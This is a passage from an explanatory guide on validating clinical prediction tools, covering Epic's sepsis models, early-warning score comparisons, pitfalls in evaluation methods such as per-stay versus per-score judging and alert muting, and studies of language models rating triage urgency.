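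Singh attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes are an imprecise way to define sepsis. So both AUROCs could be accurate, as with the three definitions at Mass General Brigham. But the Michigan figure was more useful to a hospital that wanted to find patients whose sepsis its staff had not yet recognised.

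Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. News reports gave this as 7%, but that is a share of all patients with sepsis, including the many whom staff treated promptly. It is fairer to count only the patients treated late. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, and about 680 of them (40%) did not get timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged 183 of roughly 870 late-treated patients, or about a fifth. That is some help if the flags came early enough, but the model flagged 38 patients in total for each of the 183.

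### Why nine hospitals got nine results

The model might have been a bad fit for Michigan. A second study tested the same version at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the separate results from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

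| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

None of the nine reached the bottom of Epic's range. At hospital A the model was barely better than a coin toss.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC, so something else about these hospitals must have made the task harder. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. At a cancer centre, a patient without sepsis may have a fever, a fast pulse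 and a low blood count from chemotherapy, whereas at a small community hospital the model mostly has to distinguish septic patients from people with problems such as a broken wrist.

The researchers concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But a hospital's sepsis rate doesn't reliably predict its AUROC. In the table, hospital E had more sepsis than hospital H and a much higher AUROC. A hospital can't rely on an AUROC measured at another hospital, even one in the same network.

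### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic released version 2 in the second half of 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

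Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four health systems after each had retrained it. They used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
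| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts per case, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case, sepsis at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Version 2 is clearly better. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were close to what outsiders found.

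The row on usable scores excludes some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is back, because the early scores fluctuate too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan that was almost a third of all sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the rest, so the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. Staff may have recognised many of the excluded patients without help, since they were already sick on arrival. But a hospital that plans its staffing around a sensitivity of 60% should know which patients that figure leaves out, and the share left out will depend partly on how fast its laboratory returns blood counts.

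The results in the last three rows differ so much because they use different definitions of success. In an encounter-level evaluation, the model is assessed once per hospital visit, so an alert on Monday counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis on Friday. In a prediction-level evaluation, every score is assessed separately, and Wong and colleagues did this with several time limits. When sepsis had to follow within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Sensitivity also fell, to between 25% and 44%, because many scores in the hours before sepsis were below the threshold. The prediction-level AUROC was 0.75 at Michigan and 0.86 at both Emory and MetroHealth.

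The right count for a hospital to use depends on what the alert is for. Four to eight alerts per case is tolerable if the response is to put the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. If each alert calls a nurse to the bedside to check for imminent sepsis, the four-hour figure of 24 to 69 is closer to the workload. The researchers also simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This would have left staff with far fewer alerts, but a low proportion would still have been right.

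The model also did nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only its predictions from before clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis, by ordering antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate blood test. The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 1's performance fell more under the same test.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, version 2 was sending live alerts while version 1 ran silently, because the sites depended on sepsis alerts for clinical care and couldn't turn them off. Some of version 2's alerts may have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as sepsis. The number of sepsis cases stayed close to its historical level after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. Second, every site had retrained the model, so the study doesn't show how version 2 performs without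 retraining.

### Who is in the sample

A hospital comparing its own AUROC with a published one should first check which patients each figure covers. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all visits. But 68% of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. The model could rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle much more reliably than above another patient who was ill enough to need a bed.

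The AUROC also fell across triage levels, from 0.95 at ESI level 4 to 0.74 at level 1. For scores that had to predict sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A ward manager who buys the model because of its 0.89 AUROC will therefore get weaker performance than that figure suggests.

This probably also explains part of the spread in Wong and colleagues' results. The median encounter lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, the two systems with the highest AUROCs, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours in Oregon. The researchers also note that the model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and they think it is better at finding infections patients arrive with than those that start in hospital.

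A sepsis model can keep its ranking ability when it moves from an academic health system to a community one, so the first Epic model's failures were not inevitable. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model built by Duke University's health system, at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Across 205,005 encounters, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The lowest of the four is close to the best that version 2 of the Epic model achieved anywhere, but emergency departments are the easier setting. The AUPRC, which summarises PPV across thresholds, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, much like the 0.24 for the Epic model at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3. So staff at Summa would still have had to deal with many false alarms.

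By contrast, a vendor's sepsis model for children fell short of the vendor's figures in local tests. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covered two emergency departments where only about 3 children in 1,000 had sepsis. The evaluators counted alerts as they would have worked in practice, taking account of the threshold in use and when each alert appeared. They attributed part of the difficulty to local workflows and documentation habits, which a vendor can't see from outside.

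### The vendor's figures against everyone else's

Patel and colleagues collected 22 published studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. They pooled the AUROCs for each tool and compared them with the figures in Epic's own documents. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65, well below Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. The pooled AUROCs for the tools that predict readmission and death within a year were also lower than Epic's figures. The Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80.

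The sepsis average combines eleven results, but it draws on fewer sources than that number suggests, because nine come from the nine-hospital study and two from the University of Michigan. The results also vary widely. I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was at least 93% for every tool. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any single hospital will get. Patel and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and advise hospitals at minimum to run these tools silently before using them, and to set aside money for validation and later monitoring.

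Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson cites the four-system study of version 2 and adds that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. The reply is largely right about sepsis, because all the sepsis results in the meta-analysis are for version 1 and version 2 performs much better. But the version 1 results are still the relevant ones for patients at the more than 100 health care organisations that were using that version in August 2025, when 95 were using version 2.

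### Beating the score already in use

A tool can be a poor choice even when its vendor's figure is accurate, if something simpler works better. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six early-warning scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of Yale New Haven Health, in Connecticut. Three were simple point scores: NEWS, its revision NEWS2, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were commercial products that the researchers class as AI: the Epic Deterioration Index, the Rothman Index and eCART. The outcome was death on a ward or a move from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours, and 4.6% of stays included such an event.

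Scores on different scales are hard to compare because the same number can mean different things on each. The researchers therefore used NEWS as the reference. For each of the other scores, they found the threshold whose sensitivity was closest to that of a NEWS of 5, the level that calls for an urgent assessment, and then compared how many alerts were correct.

| Score | AUROC | PPV at the matched threshold | Patients flagged during stay | Deteriorating patients flagged |
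|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 36.3% | 82.6% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 33.5% | 82.0% |

The first two columns show results for single observations, and the last two show results for whole stays. At these thresholds, eCART caught 66 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS but flagged 41,540 fewer patients in all, which saves nurses a lot of time for almost the same benefit.

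NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index at all seven campuses. Its advantage over the Rothman Index is less obvious, since the two have almost the same AUROC and the Rothman Index flagged far fewer patients in the table, though it also missed many more of those who deteriorated. With its threshold set at 7 instead of 5, NEWS flags 14.2% of patients and catches 67.3% of those who deteriorate, while the Rothman Index had to flag 21.0% to catch 70.7%.

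The researchers think eCART did best partly because it uses trends as well as current readings. Two of its most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores includes. A patient with chronic kidney failure may have abnormal readings every day without getting worse, and a score that uses only the latest readings will keep raising alerts.

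Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so a hospital should want eCART's lead and the low placing of its two commercial rivals confirmed elsewhere. The test conditions may also have favoured eCART. The team calculated eCART's scores afterwards from the records, whereas the Rothman and Epic scores came from live systems and some clinicians could see them. In earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS, though those studies defined deterioration differently.

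The Yale results also show why scores have to be compared on the same patients. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at another, where eCART had 0.866. Comparing the Epic index at the first campus with eCART at the second would make them seem about equally good, but their AUROCs differed by 0.14 on the second campus's patients. AUROCs varied by campus, but eCART had the highest at all seven.

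### Writing the stopping rule

Some researchers have proposed fixed minimums for early-warning scores of 50% sensitivity at the moderate-risk threshold and 10% PPV at the high-risk threshold. At Yale, the Epic Deterioration Index would have met both, with a sensitivity of 50.7% and a PPV of 14.5%, even though NEWS did better and is publicly available. Edelson and colleagues therefore prefer to match each new score to NEWS and compare PPVs, which is a better basis for a stopping rule than fixed minimums.

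A hospital that already uses NEWS might write: "We will set the new score to catch as many deteriorating patients as NEWS does at a threshold of 5. We will switch it on only if it flags at least a fifth fewer patients than NEWS." At Yale, eCART would have met this rule, with 36% fewer patients flagged, and the Epic index would have failed it, with 5% more. The fifth is only an example, and the hospital should choose a margin that would justify the licence, the training and the disruption of changing a routine that staff already know.

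The rule should count an ill patient without a usable score as a patient the system missed. Otherwise a model's measured sensitivity can rise because it failed to score the difficult cases. The rule should also use the cautious end of the confidence interval. If the reduction in flagged patients could plausibly be from 2% to 40%, the test was too small, and the hospital should keep running it rather than take the midpoint. If there is no existing score, the new one should be compared with what staff already do, as in the calculation of how many patients treated late the first Epic model flagged at Michigan.

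The hospital has to write all of this down before the results come in, because people who have spent a year on the project will be able to think of reasons to go ahead. If the model fails the test, the hospital can retrain it on its own records and try again, but the second test needs new patients because the hospital will have used what it learned from the first group to fix the model.

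## Testing whether warnings come early enough to matter

A sepsis alert at 3 p.m. does little good if a doctor ordered blood cultures at 2. Many validation studies would still count the alert as a success if the patient later met the official definition of sepsis. When a model scores patients repeatedly, its results also depend on whether researchers judge it once per stay or once per score. Counting late alerts as successes, or choosing one way of judging over the other, can make a model look much better than it will to the staff who get its alerts. A hospital can check for both problems in the data from a silent test.

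### Scores that echo the clinician

A patient's record shows what clinicians did as well as the patient's condition. The first Epic Sepsis Model, for example, includes antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the score can rise, and the model then appears to predict what the doctor already suspected.

Clinicians' actions alone can predict patients' outcomes fairly well. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data, such as demographics and the charges from the first day. A charge shows that someone ordered a test but not what the test found. The models still predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full medical record.

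Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first Epic model's performance depended on scores produced after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They calculated the AUROC from each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician might suspect sepsis.

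| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The PPV and sensitivity are for the hospital's alert threshold of 6. In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% is about equal to the share of all the patients who had sepsis, so staff learned almost nothing from an alert. That row matters most in practice, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

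*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, gives 53% as its lowest figure. This is the AUROC for scores from before the blood culture order, even if clinicians had already ordered other tests or treatments. Using only scores from before the first order for fluids barely changed the AUROC (0.61), but using only those from before the first lactate test or blood culture lowered it to 0.49. The model seems to have relied more on clinicians' decisions to test than on their decisions to treat.

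Some of the fall occurs because the record holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate this effect from the Epic model's reliance on clinicians, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they removed predictions made after the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By rough subtraction, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the harder task and 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians. For a hospital, this split matters less than the finding that the Epic model wasn't identifying patients before the staff did.

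The first version also gave little warning in two Houston emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits and found a median lead time of 0 minutes. The model produced alerts in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis at some point, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 31.4%. But in half of the 2,253, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Counting those alerts as incorrect lowers the PPV to about 16%. When the researchers counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, the PPV was 7.6%.

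Version 2 holds up much better, since its AUROC barely fell in a similar test at four health systems. Wong and colleagues found that, among the patients it caught there, the median alert came 1.4 hours ahead of clinicians at Emory and 7.1 hours ahead at Michigan.

Dutta and colleagues also tried the Michigan test on version 2. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they removed scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order. This test was easy to pass because they had dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or antibiotics, so the new cut-off removed few scores that they hadn't already left out. For SEP-1, the AUROC fell only slightly, which is better evidence because SEP-1 onset depends on vital signs and organ function.

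Excluding scores generated after the first lactate order had a larger effect, lowering the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the cut-off also changed the mix of patients being compared. An AUROC of 0.75 is still well above version 1's result at Michigan, which was close to chance.

### One verdict per stay or one per score

The second problem can remain even when every score comes before treatment. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations. The model ran silently, without retraining on local patients, and a score of 25 or more counted as an alert.

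The encounter-level evaluation used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score in the whole stay. The prediction-level evaluation started two hours after admission. Every hour, it took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. It then calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

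When the model was judged hour by hour instead of once per stay, its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Its PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for each true one instead of six.

A hypothetical example with two patients shows how this can happen. Patient A develops sepsis 19 hours after arriving, and patient B goes home without it after seven hours. For simplicity, the model scores them every two hours. Scores that would raise an alert are in bold.

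| Hours since arrival | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 12 | 16 | **28** | **40** | **30** | **35** | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Patient B | 22 | 19 | 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The model performs perfectly when judged once per stay. Patient A's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis is 35, and patient B's highest score is 22. The sick patient ranks above the well one, so the AUROC is 1. Only patient A reaches the threshold, so sensitivity, specificity and PPV are all 100%.

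We can now judge each of the 12 scores separately. Four of them, patient A's scores from hour 12 onwards, precede sepsis by eight hours or less. The model alerts four times, but only the alert at hour 12 is correct, so its PPV is 25%. Patient A's scores at hours 14, 16 and 18 are below the threshold, so the model's sensitivity is also 25%. The AUROC compares each of the four scores that precede sepsis with each of the other eight, which makes 32 pairs. The score that precedes sepsis is higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.5.

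### Why the highest score flatters

The once-per-stay method hides two kinds of error in this example. It leaves out Patient A's false alerts at hours 6, 8 and 10 because they fall outside the eight-hour window. It also leaves out the low scores at hours 14 to 18 because a higher one came before them. As a result, the evaluation gave the model full marks even though the score was falling as sepsis approached. The problem is worse if researchers take the highest score from the entire stay. *Signatures of illness in children requiring unplanned intubation*, a study of a model for paediatric intensive care, points out that this score may come long before or long after the diagnosis.

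The length of the window matters as well, because more scores mean more chances of a high one. Suppose the software produced a random number every 15 minutes. A patient with a full eight-hour window before sepsis would get 32 numbers. Someone without sepsis who went home after 4.7 hours, the median for such patients in Boston, would get about 19. The highest of the 51 numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it belongs to the patient with sepsis is

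32 / (32 + 19) = 0.63.

The software would get an AUROC of 0.63 from this comparison even though its scores contain no information about either patient. A real model's successive scores resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller.

Differences in window length can also lower the AUROC. A quarter of the Boston patients without sepsis stayed for more than 30 hours, long enough for about 120 random numbers, and the same calculation then gives 0.21. Many of the septic patients also fell ill too soon after arrival to have a full eight-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the once-per-stay method tends to inflate the AUROC overall, but the windows alone could raise or lower it.

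The length of time over which patients are scored also affects how to interpret the Michigan results. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86, and random scores compared over stays of those lengths would give an AUROC of 0.76. Some of the 0.87 in the first row of the table may therefore reflect long stays. The second row has the opposite imbalance, because scores for patients with sepsis counted only until they met the criteria, typically five hours after arrival, while the others' scores counted until discharge. The 0.62 in that row may therefore understate the model's performance.

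Part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.62 reflects a harder test rather than an inflated score. The hour-by-hour method compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. By the second day, most people with minor problems have gone home, which leaves fewer easy comparisons.

Other hospitals have found a much smaller gap. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per score, also with an eight-hour limit, though they had trained the model on local patients. So a hospital can't get the per-score figure by subtracting a standard amount from a vendor's per-stay figure, and has to calculate both.

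The choice of method can even change which model a developer picks. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, trained five kinds of model on the same hospital data in several ways. In one version, each model made one prediction at a fixed interval before sepsis, or before a randomly chosen time if the patient never had it. In another, it made repeated predictions throughout the stay. The best AUROC was 0.906 in the first version and 0.756 in the second. Extra trees, the best model in the first version, came last in the second, with 0.566. Staff on a ward can't time a prediction to a fixed interval before sepsis, because they don't know when it will start.

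### When an early alert silences a later one

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, so staff don't keep getting the same warning. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

Patient A shows why. The first alert comes at hour 6 and mutes the system until hour 14. That spares the staff two false alerts, at hours 8 and 10, but blocks the alert at hour 12, the only one within eight hours of sepsis. By hour 14 the score has dropped below 25, so the staff get no more alerts. The researchers think this happens often, because patients who develop sepsis commonly have early false alerts. Muting would then most affect the patients the system is meant to find.

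Whether muting harms patient A depends on what the nurse did at hour 6. If the nurse began checking the patient every hour, the later alert would have added little. If the nurse found nothing wrong and moved on, muting would have blocked that alert when a second look was worthwhile.

The figure of 0.53 could also exaggerate the damage. If every muted hour counts as an hour without an alert, even a correct alert creates misses, because it mutes the following hours while the patient is still about to develop sepsis. Those hours count as misses even though the staff have already been warned. Muting also doesn't change the underlying score, which a nurse could still see on a list of patients.

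Muting periods can be shorter or longer than eight hours. The intensive care system in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) muted alarms for 30 minutes, and reset sooner if the patient went into circulatory failure and recovered. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* compared no muting with muting for 12 and 24 hours in P-WIN, a model for children in intensive care. Before any patient depends on the alerts, a hospital can make the same comparison with its silent scores to see which true alerts each muting rule would block.

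### What a validation report should state

A validation report should give the time horizon, meaning how soon after an alert the event must occur for the alert to count as correct. A minimum time between the two is also useful. In *P-WIN deployment*, an account of the same children's model running silently, an alert counted as catching a deterioration only if it came between 1 and 24 hours beforehand, so an alert five minutes before a cardiac arrest would not have counted.

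The report should show which scores it excluded because treatment had started. The hospital can ask for two AUROCs, one using all scores before the onset of sepsis and one using only those before the first order for a culture, antibiotics or lactate. The definition of onset has to be independent of those orders, or the two figures will match by design.

Median lead time is not enough on its own, because it covers only the patients the system caught. In Boston, version 2 caught 62% of sepsis cases with a median lead time of two hours, so only about 31% of all sepsis patients had at least two hours' warning. A quarter of the patients it caught, or about 16% of all sepsis patients, had at least five hours' warning.

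Very long lead times are suspicious, because a system could get the longest ones by flagging every patient on arrival. At Oregon Health & Science University, a quarter of version 2's lead times were longer than 81 hours, and an alert that early may have had nothing to do with the infection that followed.

The report should also state how long muting lasts, what ends it early, and whether the PPV and sensitivity were calculated on the alerts before or after muting.

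The report should also state its unit of analysis. Judging the model once per hospital stay suits a decision that staff make once, such as whether to put a patient on a watch list. It's fairest to take every patient's score at the same point, because that removes the advantage of a longer window. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (2020) did this with Kaiser Permanente's deterioration model, using the scores from four hours after admission.

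Judging every score suits a rapid-response team that has to choose between patients. At 3 p.m. on Friday, the team needs to know who is most at risk now, and a patient's highest score on Tuesday doesn't help. But this method counts the same event repeatedly. With Kaiser Permanente's hourly scores and a 12-hour horizon, one deterioration can produce up to 12 correct predictions, so patients who decline slowly count for more than those who decline suddenly. Scores from the same patient also aren't independent, a limitation that *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* acknowledges in its own analysis. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole stays, as they did at Mass General Brigham, because treating thousands of near-identical scores as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

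Neither unit quite suits an alert that interrupts someone, so PPV should be calculated over the alerts that staff would receive after muting, and sensitivity should be the share of events that had an alert in time. The circulatory-failure study measured sensitivity this way. After muting, patient A has one alert, 13 hours before sepsis. It counts as a false alarm under an eight-hour horizon and as a success under P-WIN's 24-hour limit.

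## Testing language models that judge urgency

A silent test works because a frozen model gives the same record the same score every time. A large language model that reads a triage note or chats with a patient may not be this consistent. Its answer depends on what the patient was asked and on the wording of the patient's message and the hospital's instructions. The answer can also vary between runs, because these models usually choose each word partly at random, and it can change permanently when the vendor updates the model.

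How much a model's urgency ratings vary between runs depends on the task. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, built a triage tool on GPT-5.2 and ran it 20 times on each of 40 written cases. On average, 17 of the 20 runs gave the case's most common Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, sent each chatbot the same messages three times and got nearly identical answers. The GPT-5.2 tool interviewed a simulated patient afresh in every run, so small differences had more chances to grow.

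Testers can also lose access to a model. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed requests less than five months later, they could no longer reach Grok-3 or Grok-4 through the same service.

### The same case, asked two ways

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 914 descriptions of medical problems from chatbot conversations, forum posts, patient messages and written cases. The task was to decide whether the person should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours or go to an emergency department now. The main results cover the 527 cases with one clear answer. Each of 12 models handled every case twice, once by picking one of the four options and once by replying as it would to a user. Another model, GPT-4.1, then judged how urgent each reply made the problem sound.

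| Model | Picking a level: correct | Over-triage | Under-triage | Replying: correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

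All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more when they replied in conversation. GPT-5.4 was correct equally often in both formats, but its under-triage rate doubled in conversation. In a common failure, a model responded to an emergency by first suggesting a call to the doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital only further down. The models' ranking also changed with the format. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first to sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, rose from eighth to first.

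GPT-4.1 may have misread some replies, since it agreed with two human raters only 75% to 84% of the time, though the humans agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Random misreadings would make some replies seem more urgent and others less urgent, but when a model's two answers differed, the conversational one was less urgent in 91% of cases. A hospital that wants a chatbot to advise patients should therefore test the replies patients will read. If the tool only shows a nurse the urgency level, the first three columns are the better guide.

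### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases

Weilnhammer and colleagues found the opposite bias in March and April 2026. They gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four levels from routine care to immediate assessment. The chatbots chose the wrong level 786 times, and 763 of those errors were over-triage. They recognised 94.4% of emergencies but only 19.6% of the cases that needed assessment within a week, most of which they rated as more urgent.

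The other 23 errors were missed emergencies (5.5% of the 415 emergency trials). In each, the chatbot recommended assessment within 24–48 hours. The chatbots' explanations often described the person as getting much worse, but cited the absence of a familiar sign, such as active suicidal intent, as the reason for the lower urgency level.

Most of the over-triage seems to come from where the chatbots set the boundaries between urgency levels. They ranked the cases in much the same order, and when the researchers relabelled each chatbot's answers with a fixed rule, accuracy rose and no additional emergencies were missed. But the researchers tested the rule only on reworded versions of the same cases, so a hospital would have to check it on new patients.

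A looser question did not cause under-triage here. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies when the researchers removed the definitions of the levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation. This result may differ from AcuityBench's because the request still asked when any assessment should happen, and because one sentence leaves little room for a soft opening.

The test was also easier than a real conversation, because few people in a crisis write messages as long and detailed as the ones it used. Language models wrote both the cases and the messages, which had a median length of 564 words and were meant to contain every fact needed to choose a level.

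Finished products can behave differently from the models they are built on. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies in an earlier structured test, and that other people's opinions in the message could sway it. OpenEvidence, a product for doctors, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark. It under-triaged 25% when the description contained only symptoms and none when the description also contained objective clinical data.

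### When the model has to ask

Triage requires gathering facts before judging urgency. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested these two skills separately, using emergency records from MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In the first experiment, each of 11 models played the nurse and questioned a simulated patient for ten rounds. In the second, every model read the same finished conversations and chose an ESI level, so the last two columns below do not depend on how well each model had asked questions.

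| Model | Patient's facts obtained in ten rounds | Agreement with the recorded level | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 0.30 | 33.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |

The agreement column gives the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared distance between the two sets of levels) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

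A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the distances are squared, an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most facts of any model but also under-triaged the most patients. All 11 models had obtained about 53% of the facts after six rounds, and they differed only in what they asked after that. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 are the newest models in any of the tests described here, though both have since had successors. They still rated about two in five patients as less urgent than the nurse had. The nurse's recorded level is an imperfect standard, but errors in it are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

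More conversation may not help a model that relies too heavily on the patient's first complaint. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models increasingly long portions of triage conversations, starting with the four turns in which the patient gives the reason for coming. The models' kappa was between 0.59 and 0.70 when they had the full written record. With the conversations, it was lower at every stage and barely improved after those first turns. Deleting later turns had almost no effect, unlike deleting the opening ones.

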